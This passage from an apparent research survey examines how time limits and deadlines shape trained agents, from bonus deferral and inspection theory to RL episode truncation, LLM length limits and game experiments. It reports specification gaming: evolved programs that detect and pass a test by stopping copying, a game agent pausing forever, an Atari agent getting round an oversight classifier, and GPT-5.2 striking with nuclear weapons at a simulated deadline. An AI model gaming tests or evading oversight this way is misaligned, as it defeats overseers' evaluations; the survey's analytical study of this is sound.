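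The employer does best to pay only for the record that most strongly suggests care. For a loan officer, this might be a loan that hasn't defaulted. Suppose careful loans default at a rate of 10% a year and careless ones at 30%. The chance that a loan survives *t* years is then e^(−0.1*t*) with care and e^(−0.3*t*) without it. If a careful officer values the prospect of the bonus at *B*, a careless one values it at *B* × e^(−0.2*t*). The difference has to cover the cost of taking care, *k*:

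$$B \times I(t) \ge k, \qquad I(t) = 1 - e^{-0.2t}$$

*I*(*t*) measures how well the record at time *t* separates care from carelessness. It rises over time, so waiting allows a smaller *B*. Waiting also has a price, because the employee discounts future pay more heavily than the employer does. If the difference in their discount rates, Δ*r*, is 10% a year, a bonus that the employee values at *B* costs the employer *B* × e^(0.1*t*). The employer should wait until the proportional growth of *I*(*t*) has fallen to Δ*r*:

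$$\frac{I'(t)}{I(t)} = \Delta r$$

In this example, that takes about 5.5 years. If care costs the officer $10,000, the scheme costs the employer about $26,000 in present value. Paying after one year would cost $61,000, because the evidence is weak and the bonus has to be large. Paying after 20 years would cost $75,000, because the officer hardly values money that far in the future.

The calculation assumes that the officer has no better job offer. If the employer has to pay more anyway to recruit someone, weaker evidence is enough and the bonus can come sooner. Sometimes the best contract has two payments, an early one mainly to attract the employee and a late one to reward care.

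Hoffmann and colleagues are more optimistic about deferral than Foster and Young because they model a different situation. Their employer knows how often carefully and carelessly made loans default, and the loan officer cannot change those rates to suit the payment date. Foster and Young's manager can choose a bet that will probably survive until any date the investors pick. Deferral works best when bad conduct can be reliably detected by the time the bonus is due.

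### Scheduled and surprise inspections

Employers can also change when they inspect work. People tend to prepare for an announced inspection and relax afterward, but if inspections are a surprise, the chance of one on any given day may be too low to affect anyone's behavior.

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, explains the trade-off by comparing school tests to speed traps. Suppose the police can watch 10 miles of a 100-mile road, and the fine for speeding on any mile is $100. If drivers don't know which miles the police are watching, speeding costs them an average of $10 per mile, which deters anyone who gains less than that. If drivers gain $20 per mile, keeping the locations secret deters no one, and the police do better to announce where they are, so that drivers slow down for at least those 10 miles. Similarly, Lazear recommends announcing the exact contents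 of a test to students who find learning difficult, because they may not study at all if they could be tested on anything.

The police can also concentrate their efforts at unpredictable times. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) shows that this can be part of the best policy, and finds support for the theory in Belgian traffic data.

Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, study a firm whose effort gradually affects its quality. Customers learn the quality only when a regulator inspects it, and the firm's income depends on what they believe. Let τ be the time until the next inspection, *r* the firm's discount rate, λ the rate at which quality responds to effort, and *k* the cost of effort. The firm will always make a full effort if, at every moment,

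$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-(r+\lambda)\tau}\right] \ge \frac{k(r+\lambda)}{\lambda}$$

The left side shrinks as the next inspection gets further away, both because the firm discounts the future and because today's quality may not last until then. If *r* is 0.1 and λ and *k* are both 0.4, the left side must be at least 0.5. With a fixed schedule, the regulator has to inspect about every 1.4 years, or the firm will slack just after each visit. If inspections are a surprise and equally likely at any moment, one every two years on average is enough. A fixed schedule requires more inspections because it makes the incentive stronger than necessary just before a visit, whereas a constant risk of inspection keeps it at the required level throughout.

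Scheduled inspections are better when the regulator mainly wants information, as in aircraft safety checks, because there is little to learn just after an inspection. If both aims matter, the best policy can be to leave a firm alone for a fixed period after each inspection, then inspect some firms immediately and the rest at random times.

Predictable inspections can also produce the most compliance when firms can report their own violations. In *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021), the regulator suspends its periodic inspections of a firm that admits a breach, for as long as the breach lasts.

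### What carries over to trained agents

Stein's result can hold even if the agent does not think about investors. Suppose a designer believes that every policy inflates its score by 10 points, and so subtracts 10 from each score. This leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so training still favours inflation. Unlike Stein's investors, though, the designer may be able to see when an agent borrows from later performance. They can let a simulation run for another quarter, or examine the code an agent wrote as well as its test results.

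Foster and Young's result depends on fees that never fall below zero, but a trainer can give negative rewards. If the reward is the fund's gain or loss, the bet earns 10 points ten times out of 11 and loses 100 points once, for an average of zero. Penalties can drive away good fund managers, who can refuse the job or invest their deposit elsewhere, but a policy has neither option. The trainer can also repeat the test, and about 380 of 1,000 five-year runs would contain a crash.

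A pass-or-fail test removes this protection because it gives zero for any failure, however harmful, which restores the floor that Foster and Young's manager exploits. The protection can also fail when large losses are too rare to show up in training. Suppose an action gains 1 point but loses a million points once in 100,000 runs. It loses 9 points on average, yet there is a 90% chance that 10,000 training runs will contain only gains.

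Clawback in its usual form doesn't transfer to trained models, because a model has no savings to recover. An employee may also take more care just because the contract mentions a clawback, whereas a basic reinforcement learner changes only after a penalty has entered its rewards. The trainer therefore has to wait for the late outcome and attribute it to the action that caused it.

Waiting is easier in one respect, because a model doesn't spend its reward and so the trainer doesn't have to compensate it for delay. A result that arrives on day 180 can count at full weight towards an action taken on day 1. With Δ*r* at zero, Hoffmann and colleagues' formula implies that the trainer should wait as long as useful evidence keeps arriving.

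Inspection theory applies mainly when checks take a lot of labor or compute. In a simulation that takes little compute, the trainer can check every step. If people have to review the work, random checks stop an agent from preparing for a known date. Checking 1% of steps with a penalty 100 times as large gives the same average penalty as checking them all, but the learner encounters the penalty far less often. Unpredictable checks don't help with late harms unless some of them come after the harm has appeared, and random endings have the same limitation.

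Waiting for outcomes makes feedback slower and noisier. If outcomes take six months to arrive, a trainer who waits for each batch before the next update can make only two updates a year, and the agent's users or software may have changed by then. Unrelated events also affect the score during the wait. Suppose an early action changes the final score by 1 point, and every later step adds independent random variation of about the same size. Detecting the action's effect after 100 steps then takes about 100 times as many runs as detecting it after one.

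This is consistent with Hoffmann and colleagues' finding that a longer record is never less informative, because the employer in their model knows how each piece of evidence relates to the employee's action and can ignore whatever is irrelevant. A trainer who adds up all the later rewards includes the irrelevant ones. A trainer who can trace a late failure to a particular early action, such as the code change that introduced a bug, can remove much of the noise but still has to wait for the failure.

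## Experiments with simulated robots and games

With simulated agents, researchers can train the same algorithm several times and change only how it handles the end of the episode. An employer can't make the equivalent comparison by hiring the same loan officer twice, once with a known bonus date and once without.

### The Hopper's dive and the Queue of Cars

Pardo and colleagues trained PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, on 19 simulated control tasks, with and without the remaining time as an extra input. Both versions used the same ten random seeds, so that input was the only planned difference.

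The Hopper is a one-legged simulated robot that earns reward for moving forward and a bonus for staying upright, and the episode ends if it falls. With a limit of 300 steps, an agent that received the remaining time as an input hopped along efficiently, then threw itself forward just before time ran out. The dive gained distance, and the fall came too late to reduce its reward. An agent without this input did not learn to dive. When later rewards counted as much as immediate ones, its training became unstable, and it sometimes learned to stand still and collect the bonus.

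This controlled comparison shows that the clock made the dive possible. Pardo and colleagues describe the dive at only one time limit, so they did not show that its timing changes with the limit. But falling earlier would have reduced the robot's reward, so the limit is the obvious explanation for the timing.

On many of the other tasks, agents that couldn't observe the remaining time at first did as well as those that could, but then stopped improving. Better agents fall less often and so reach the time limit more often, which made returns less consistent for agents that couldn't tell when the episode would end.

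In a task called Queue of Cars, the time left affects how much risk an agent takes. A driver is stuck in a slow queue, nine slots from an exit, and earns 1 point for reaching the exit. Staying in the queue moves the car forward one slot with probability 0.5. Overtaking moves it forward with probability 0.8 but causes a crash with probability 0.1.

Suppose the car is one slot from the exit, and a failed attempt to overtake leaves it in place unless it crashes. With one step left, the driver should overtake, which has an 80% chance of success, compared with 50% for staying in the queue. With two steps left, the driver should stay in the queue first, which gives a 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90% chance of reaching the exit, compared with 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 88% for overtaking first. A driver with nine slots to cover in nine steps has a 13% chance of success by overtaking every time and a 0.2% chance by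 staying in the queue.

The agent with a clock learned to adapt in this way. Agents without one learned a fixed mix of safe and dangerous moves for each position, and the mix varied between training runs.

Some designers now deliberately give agents a clock input. *Temporal Self-Imitation Learning* (2026) cites a robot control policy that receives the remaining time so that users can change its pace after training.

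### Learning to continue from short episodes

For a robot that should keep hopping, Pardo and colleagues left out the clock and changed the learning rule. Many algorithms learn by moving their estimate of a state's value toward a target. Let *r* be the reward for the latest step, *s′* the state it led to, *k* the number of steps left before it, and *v* the current value estimate. The targets are:

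| What happens after the step | Fixed-length task, with a clock | Continuing task |
|---|---|---|
| The robot falls | $r$ | $r$ |
| Time runs out | $r$ | $r + \gamma v(s')$ |
| The run goes on | $r + \gamma v(s', k-1)$ | $r + \gamma v(s')$ |

Apart from the clock, the two rules differ only in the row for the time limit. Suppose a Hopper earns 1 point per step and could hop forever, and γ is 0.99. A mid-hop state is then worth 100 points. At the time limit, the continuing rule gives a target of 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, while the fixed-length rule gives 1. An agent that uses the fixed-length rule without a clock will therefore move its estimate for the same pose sometimes toward 100 and sometimes toward 1.

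Pardo and colleagues compared the rules on a small grid with a goal worth 50 points in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move lost the agent 1 point, and episodes lasted at most three steps. Under the fixed-length rule, an agent with a clock went to the nearest goal if it had time and otherwise stayed put, while an agent without a clock set off for the nearest goal even when it couldn't get there in time. Under the continuing rule, the agent headed for the 50-point goal from everywhere, despite the three-step limit in training.

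The continuing rule also worked on simulated robots. A Hopper trained with it on 200-step episodes kept going for at least a million steps, or more than two hours. In a separate comparison with 300-step training episodes and test runs of up to a million steps, agents trained with the rule did much better than standard agents on both the Hopper and a two-legged walker. They also beat standard agents trained on 1,000-step episodes. A third task, pushing a cube to a series of targets, gave a similar result with 50-step training episodes and 1,000-step tests.

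The long hop also shows that the agent had no hidden habit of diving at the old limit, because a fall at step 200 would have ended the run.

Mishandling time limits can cause problems that seem unrelated to them. Earlier researchers had found that agents could learn much more slowly when they stored more past experience to relearn from. Pardo and colleagues reproduced this in a maze-like grid with a 200-step limit, averaging over 30 random seeds. When they bootstrapped at the time limit, the agent learned much faster and the amount of stored experience made almost no difference. They attribute the slowdown to old records of running out of time, which reflect how the agent used to behave and become misleading as it improves.

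### From one flag to two

Gym, the library that most researchers used for their training environments, made this mistake easy to make. After each step it returned an observation, a reward, a flag called "done" and some extra information. According to *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, from the library's maintainers at the Farama Foundation, "done" meant only that the environment needed resetting. The reason for the reset was in the extra information, but code that didn't check it still ran without an error.

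Gymnasium, Gym's successor, returns separate "terminated" and "truncated" flags. The correction to the learning code is one word, as Gymnasium's documentation shows. In simplified form, the incorrect line comes first:

```
target = reward + gamma * (1 - done) * next_value
target = reward + gamma * (1 - terminated) * next_value
```

When "done" is 1, the incorrect line removes the value of the next state, whatever stopped the run.

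The Farama Foundation's *v0.25.0 Release notes* call most implementations of deep reinforcement learning incorrect for this reason.

Programs that ran many environments in parallel still had a related problem. Each environment reset itself as soon as an episode ended, so the main observation came from the new episode. The old episode's final observation, which the program needed for bootstrapping, was again in the extra information. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium v1.0* announced in 2024 that the library would return the final observation directly.

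The designer has to decide whether a task's ending should be flagged as a termination or a truncation. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car race with a fixed number of laps. If the finish counts as a termination, the agent should drive as fast as it can, even if it would crash just after the line. If the finish counts as a truncation, the agent learns to drive as though the race continued, which is safer but slower. Gymnasium's standard time limit marks the ending as a truncation, so a designer whose task really ends at the limit has to change the label.

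Bootstrapping at time limits but not at true endings is now standard practice for algorithms that learn from stored experience, according to *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Training programs collect experience in batches, and a batch may fill up in the middle of an episode for reasons unrelated to the task. Newer software such as *rl-triton* (2026), a set of fast routines for these calculations, treats the edge of a batch separately from both terminations and truncations.

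*Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) describes an alternative to bootstrapping, which is to keep the simulation running past the nominal limit until the missing rewards hardly matter. If no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$, the rewards missing after *n* extra steps add up to at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{n}\, r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ at 0.99 and a maximum reward of 1 per step, an episode must run for 459 extra steps before the discounted sum of all later rewards is certain to be below 1 point. Adding these steps doesn't require an accurate value estimate, but it more than doubles the length of a 300-step episode.

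### Evolved creatures and game-playing programs

Many of the best-known examples of agents exploiting a time limit or a test are anecdotes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures by repeatedly copying and varying the highest scorers. Lehman, Clune and colleagues chose the most striking stories from 90 submissions, so the collection shows what can happen but not how often.

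In 1994 Karl Sims tried to evolve creatures that could walk, and scored them on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. They evolved to be tall and rigid and to fall over, some with a somersault. A creature gains speed from falling only once, so the short test probably favoured this strategy. Suppose a fall carries a creature 2 metres. Its average speed is 0.2 metres per second over ten seconds but only 0.02 over 100 seconds, so a creature that crawls at 0.1 metres per second would outscore it only in the longer test.

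Sims let each simulated creature collapse into a stable position before scoring began, rather than lengthening the trial. For swimming creatures, Sims gave more weight to speed late in the test, so that a single push at the start would count for less. This weighting would also make a sprint at the end count for more.

In another story, Charles Ofria was studying self-copying programs and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, the system tested the new program in isolation from the normal run and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs.

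Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but programs evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying, so some passed the test by luck. He solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent during the normal run. This was not a planned experiment, but the series of fixes makes the cause clearer than a single observation would.

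Other programs have kept an episode from ending. In 2013 Tom Murphy built playfun, which plays Nintendo games in an emulator. It first finds numbers in the game's memory that rose while Murphy played, then tries many sequences of button presses and chooses the one that most increases those numbers. In Tetris it stacked the pieces badly and never completed a line. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it paused the game and never resumed.

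On its last life in Bubble Bobble, playfun paused the game for about a thousand frames until its search found a sequence that killed three monsters, then resumed play. Murphy suspected that pausing also scored as modest progress, because some numbers in memory, such as the position in the music, kept rising. These are single observations of a program that searches ahead, so they are weak evidence of what training on scored episodes produces.

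In the Atari game Road Runner, trained agents learned to lose a life at a precise moment so that they could repeat part of Level 1, where they earned more points than on Level 2. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) credit earlier researchers with the discovery and describe the strategy as a local optimum, meaning that small changes to it lower the score even though a very different strategy would do better. The behaviour is partly a failure to learn the rest of the game, since an agent that had mastered Level 2 would have had less reason to go back.

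Saunders and colleagues tried to prevent these deaths. A person watched the agent for 4.5 hours and blocked any move that was about to lose a life on Level 1, and a classifier trained on those decisions then took over. After 16 million frames, the agent got around the classifier by waiting for the Coyote in the top right corner of the screen. The researchers corrected mistakes in the classifier's training data and retrained it, which cut deaths to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without any oversight. This comparison measures how well the blocking worked, but to confirm why the agent died on purpose, the researchers would have had to change the rules, for example by restarting it on Level 2 after each death.

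*Back to Basics* (2018) describes a similar loop in the game Qbert. The agent jumped off the platform when an enemy was next to it, and the enemy followed. Killing the enemy earned enough points for a new life, and the agent kept repeating the sequence. The authors observed this behavior while comparing training algorithms and did not test its cause.

### Imitation learning and the state after the end

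A less visible problem is the bias toward long or short episodes that can arise when every reward has the same sign. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reports controlled experiments on this bias in adversarial imitation learning, where a classifier rewards an agent for resembling an expert.

One test removed the expert by replacing the trained classifier in a Hopper's standard reward formula with one that always output 0.5, so every step earned the same positive reward. The Hopper still reached about a third of the expert's score and outperformed a policy trained to copy the expert's actions directly. Because falling ended the episode, the constant reward was enough to teach the robot to stay up.

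The same formula fails when the expert finishes quickly. Suppose an expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. An agent could instead reach state 2, return to state 1 and then follow the expert's path to the goal. The reward is −log(1 − *D*), where *D* is the classifier's estimate that a move came from the expert. A fully trained classifier gives a *D* of 0.5 for moving from state 1 to state 2 and two thirds for moving to the goal. With base-10 logarithms, these moves earn about 0.30 and 0.48. Going back earns nothing, because the expert never does it.

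With γ at 0.99, the expert's route earns

$$0.30 + 0.99 \times 0.48 \approx 0.77$$

and the detour earns

$$0.30 + 0 + 0.99^2 \times 0.30 + 0.99^3 \times 0.48 \approx 1.06$$

The agent therefore scores higher by delaying the goal, even though the classifier has correctly identified the unnecessary move.

To repair this, Kostrikov and colleagues added an "absorbing state", which the agent enters when an episode terminates and never leaves, and had the classifier learn a reward for it as for any other state. If that reward is $r_{\text{end}}$ per step, the return from the final step becomes

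$$r_T + \frac{\gamma\, r_{\text{end}}}{1-\gamma}$$

Suppose the absorbing state in the example also earns 0.30 per step and the other rewards stay the same. The detour gains 0.29 points but delays entry into the absorbing state by two steps, which loses about 0.59, so the expert's route is now better. The absorbing state's reward works like a terminal value, but the classifier learns it from the demonstrations.

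Kostrikov and colleagues tested the absorbing-state repair on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as quickly as possible or push one block next to another. People demonstrated the tasks in virtual reality. The agent without an absorbing state failed completely with 600 demonstrations, while the agent with the repair learned quickly.

A different reward formula, which allows both positive and negative rewards, still needed the repair. Early in training, the classifier easily distinguishes the agent's behavior from the expert's, so most rewards are negative and the agent often learns to end the episode instead of imitating the expert.

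### Length limits in training language models

The question of what a time limit means also applies to language models. A model ends its answer by producing a special end marker, so the length of the episode depends on the model (*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, 2026). Trainers also set a maximum number of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and cut off any answer that exceeds it.

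Bootstrapping is harder for a language model than for a robot. The reward usually depends on the final answer, which a cut-off response doesn't have. Many popular training methods compare several complete responses to the same question and don't train a model to estimate the value of an unfinished one. Trainers have therefore tried several other rules for handling cut-off responses, and none has become standard.

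The simplest way to handle a response cut off by a length limit is to give it no reward. In the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), a limit of about 8,000 tokens initially cut off roughly 40% of a model's responses to maths problems. The model's accuracy rose at first because it finished more answers within the limit. Its accuracy on finished answers began to rise only after step 100. *PAEC* (2026) describes a milder case, in which a limit of 3,072 tokens initially cut off about a tenth of responses, and the model gradually learned to write shorter ones. In both cases, the designers set the limit to save computing power, but it also affected what training rewarded.

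This rule can also penalize good reasoning for being long. *DAPO* (2025) suggests either leaving cut-off responses out of the update (masking) or phasing in a penalty as a response nears the length limit. With a limit of 10,000 tokens and a penalty that starts at 8,000, a 9,000-token response would lose half a point and a 10,000-token response would lose a full point.

Masking has the opposite weakness, because running over the limit is then not penalized. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) found that masking every cut-off response made a coding model's outputs grow longer faster and settle closer to the limit. Performance rose quickly and then fell. Training was more stable and ended with better results when the researchers masked only the cut-off responses that were neither repetitive nor already incorrect.

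The best way to handle responses cut off at the token limit may depend on how high the limit is. *Part I* (2025), a study of training techniques for reasoning models, found that with a high limit, masking mostly removed unproductive responses from which the model could learn little. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compared masking with penalties in the last stage of its maths training, which had a limit of about 32,000 tokens. On four tests at that length, the model trained with penalties scored 1.2 to 2.9 points higher. It still led by 0.3 to 3.0 points when the researchers doubled the limit at test time, so its advantage did not come only from fitting the shorter limit.

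Treating an early stop as a failure is sometimes right. *ESPO* (2026) stops a response when the model's own signals suggest the response has gone wrong, and penalises it at that point. Stopping equally often but at random gave worse results, so the benefit came from choosing where to stop. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that cutting responses short is safe only if the learning signal doesn't depend on how they end.

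A reward for using the available time can create a new incentive at the boundary. *Timely Machine* (2026) trained a model to work within a stated time limit. Running over earns nothing, and a model that makes progress on the task gets a bonus that rises with the time it has used:

$$U(t) = \sin\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{t}{T_{\max}}\right) \quad \text{for } t \le T_{\max}$$

The bonus is 71% of its maximum halfway to the time limit and 100% at the limit. Under this formula, a model that has already finished could raise its score by waiting.

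Training limits are often shorter than the limits in later tests. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) allowed coding agents 60 turns during training and 150 during evaluation, because long training runs take more computing power. Comparing their evaluation results with those of agents trained on 150 turns could reveal habits formed around the 60-turn limit, such as submitting work before checking it.

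Evaluators also have to decide what to do with unfinished runs. In *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific requests, 258 of 1,602 runs were cut short and none succeeded, while 47.4% of the runs that stopped cleanly did. Two models with the same maximum text length had 0% and 52.8% of their runs cut short, so the limit alone doesn't explain the failures. Leaving out the unfinished runs would have raised the weakest models' scores.

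## Experiments telling language models when the end will come

Researchers can tell a language model in words when a task will end, so they can test how it responds without retraining it. Most of these tests use the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which economists had long used to study how people behave when they know the end is near.

In the usual version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. When both players know which round is last, the strategy derived by backward induction is to defect in every round.

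### Ten known rounds

People don't play this way. In *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames* (1986), Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker had 35 people each play 25 games of ten rounds, with a new anonymous opponent each game. Experienced players typically cooperated until shortly before the end. Matthew Embrey, Guillaume Fréchette and Sevgi Yuksel found a similar pattern in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018), where cooperation was high early on and broke down in the late rounds.

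Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, puts the usual human rate in the last round at 10 to 20%. The study tested 25 models on 38 games, ten of them about cooperation. The prompt gave the total number of rounds, the current round and everything both players had done so far. The models' behaviour near the end varied widely:

| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
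|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro's pattern is the best play against some opponents. The strongest models in the study, including Claude Opus and Gemini 3 Pro, played only against simple scripts. One was tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating in all ten rounds earns 30 points, while cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth earns 27 + 5 = 32. Defecting in the last two rounds earns 30, and defecting throughout earns only 14. GPT-5 Nano's play is closest to the backward-induction strategy, but it would score worst against tit-for-tat.

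The last-round defection is an end sprint, but it is also correct play, because the game really does end after round ten.

Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation fell from 100% in round one to 57% in round ten, probably because it was retaliating against scripts that defect. Across all rounds, it cooperated 92.8% of the time after the opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after the opponent had defected. If three-fifths of its opponents cooperated in round nine, those two rates alone would produce about 57% cooperation in round ten. The model therefore seems to have treated the last round like any other.

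Affonso suggests that such models value cooperation for its own sake, since their written reasoning still mentions fairness and mutual benefit in the last round. But the study can't rule out that the models don't apply backward induction to these choices. Affonso planned to test different statements of the players' goal but did not run those tests at scale. A model told to earn as many points as possible might play the last round differently.

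The comparison with people is rough because the percentages in the table combine several kinds of cooperation game, while the human figure comes from the prisoner's dilemma alone. People also play against other people, who may be about to defect. The samples for the strongest models are small, with 72 games for Claude Opus 4.6 and 61 for Gemini 3 Pro. Even so, a fall from 33 of 61 games to none is too large to be chance.

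The announced ending is the likely cause of Gemini 3 Pro's drop between rounds nine and ten, because little else changes between them. Affonso did not vary the length of a game. If the same games were run with 8 or 12 rounds and the drop moved to the new last round, that would confirm the cause.

### A stated horizon without a last-round drop

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) varied what models were told about the ending. The study tested one family of open models, Qwen 2.5, in sizes from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The models played a public goods game. In each round, each of four players receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a shared pot. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player, so contributing one token costs the giver 0.6 and earns the other three players 1.2 between them.

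In one version the prompt gave a fixed number of rounds, and in another it gave a probability that the game would continue. The instruction-tuned 32-billion-parameter model contributed between 1.8 and 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end. The smaller models, and models of every size without instruction tuning, contributed about the same in both versions.

Teo then told the models which round was the last. The largest model still contributed its usual amount at every temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's answers are) except one. Teo treats the exception as noise because it did not replicate. People in the same game contribute less as it goes on, by an average of 0.91 tokens per round in the Swiss data Teo used for comparison. The models' contributions mostly stayed level or rose.

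Teo concludes that the largest model associates "a game that may continue" with more cooperation, but doesn't work out what the current round implies. An agent can respond to a task having a fixed end and still do nothing unusual when that end arrives, so a test for end effects that looks only at the last step would miss the response.

Teo suggests that Affonso's models defected in the last round and these did not because backward induction may appear only in larger models. That could be part of the reason, but Claude Opus 4.6, one of the most capable models in Affonso's study, showed no drop. The two studies also used different games and model families.

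### Random endings

When a game ends at random, an agent can't wait for the last round to defect, but it may defect from the start if the game is likely to be short. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) tested this with prisoner's dilemma tournaments that pitted language models against each other and against ten classic strategies. In the prompt, they told each model to maximise its total score and gave it the probability that the match would end after each round.

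Suppose the opponent cooperates until the first defection and then defects for ever, a strategy called grim trigger. If the match continues with probability *q* after each round, always cooperating earns an average of

$$\frac{3}{1-q}$$

and always defecting earns

$$5 + \frac{q}{1-q}$$

Cooperating is better when *q* is above one half. The table compares these two averages with how often each model cooperated in the tournaments. The table does not account for a cap of 30 rounds, which few matches would have reached.

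| Chance of ending after each round | Points for always cooperating | Points for always defecting | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 12 | 8 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 | 2% | 96% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its play where the theory says it should. GPT-4o mini became more cooperative just when cooperation stopped paying.

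Each tournament ran only once, and the mix of opponents changed during it because better-scoring strategies received more copies after each phase. Different opponents could easily explain the gap between Gemini's 85% and 77%, but not the drop to 2%, because about three-quarters of the moves in that tournament were opening moves, which a player makes before seeing anything of its opponent. Gemini must have defected on almost all of them.

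The models also wrote a short reason for every move, and Payne and Alloui-Cros had two other models classify a tenth of them. When the match had a 75% chance of ending, Gemini's reasons mentioned the horizon in 146 of the 148 cases on which the classifiers agreed. GPT-4o mini's did so in only three of ten. One of GPT-4o mini's explanations noted the 75% chance but still favored cooperating because this could build trust if the game went on. So a model may register information about an ending without using it, and an experimenter can't assume that an announced deadline has had its intended effect.

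Short matches also changed which agents survived. Gemini averaged 2.21 points per move in the 75% tournament and GPT-4o mini 2.17, but the copying rule magnified differences between each strategy's score and the average. GPT-4o mini had disappeared by the third phase. By the fifth, 16 of the 24 players were copies of Gemini and the other eight were copies of a script that always opens by defecting. No model's weights changed, but selection over short matches can favour agents that defect even if each agent's behaviour stays the same.

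### An ending nobody had announced

A test of this kind depends on what the prompt actually contained. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, corrected their earlier paper on this point. Seven models had played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could exchange messages. The first version of the paper compared their cooperation with what theory predicts when players know which round is last, and so treated the cooperation as a departure from rational play.

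When they checked the transcripts and code, they found that every game had lasted 15 rounds, but the prompt had shown only the current round number, not the total. Cooperation can be rational in such a game if the players think the game is likely to continue. The models kept cooperating through round 15, in 89 to 95% of valid answers.

That result would be expected if models defect late only when they are told when the game will end, but it doesn't establish this, because these models were different from Affonso's and could make promises to each other. A direct test would have given the total number of rounds to half the runs and withheld it from the rest.

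The audit also found a problem with how the models' answers ended. The software cut off each answer at 1,024 tokens, and some models reached this limit before giving a move. The program that read the answers silently replaced the missing moves with fixed ones, so part of what looked like a model's strategy was set by the code. This made the published profile of one model, Kimi K2, invalid and affected the measurements in all the games.

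### Deadlines in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) reports a much stronger response to a deadline. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to full nuclear war. The more aggressive side generally gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game at once.

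Twelve games had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns, when the side with more territory would win. The other nine had no deadline in the story. Leaving out games in which a model played itself, the results were:

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 also escalated more in games with a deadline. Payne scored the actions on a scale that runs up to 1,000 for full nuclear war, with 450 for a limited nuclear strike, but the models saw only verbal descriptions of the actions. GPT-5.2's average score rose from 78 without a deadline to 200 with one. It used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

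Claude Sonnet 4's average barely changed, from 187 to 198, so its win rate seems to have fallen mainly because its opponents played differently. The fall is poor evidence that the deadline affected Claude itself. The same six games also contribute to both models' headline changes, because Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their games without a deadline and lost all three with one.

The clearest sign of a deadline effect comes from a game in which two sides competed for mineral deposits. Whoever held more territory after turn 15 would win everything. GPT-5.2 was behind at turn 15. It reasoned that "there is no future turn to recover", launched a limited nuclear strike and won.

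The rules encourage this kind of end sprint. Nuclear strikes weaken both sides' forces and invite retaliation, but neither affects the score after the last turn. A real government would have to live with the consequences. Six of the 12 deadline games ended within two turns of the deadline, and in two of those a nuclear strike settled the result on the final turn.

The deadline explains other escalations less well. In a scenario about a feared surprise attack, the deadline was turn 15, but GPT-5.2 issued a final nuclear warning on turn five. In another game of the same scenario, Gemini 3 Flash chose full nuclear war on turn four. Both models had read in the briefing that the side striking first would probably survive and that success required decisive nuclear action. They escalated with at least ten turns left, so the briefing explains their choices better than the deadline does.

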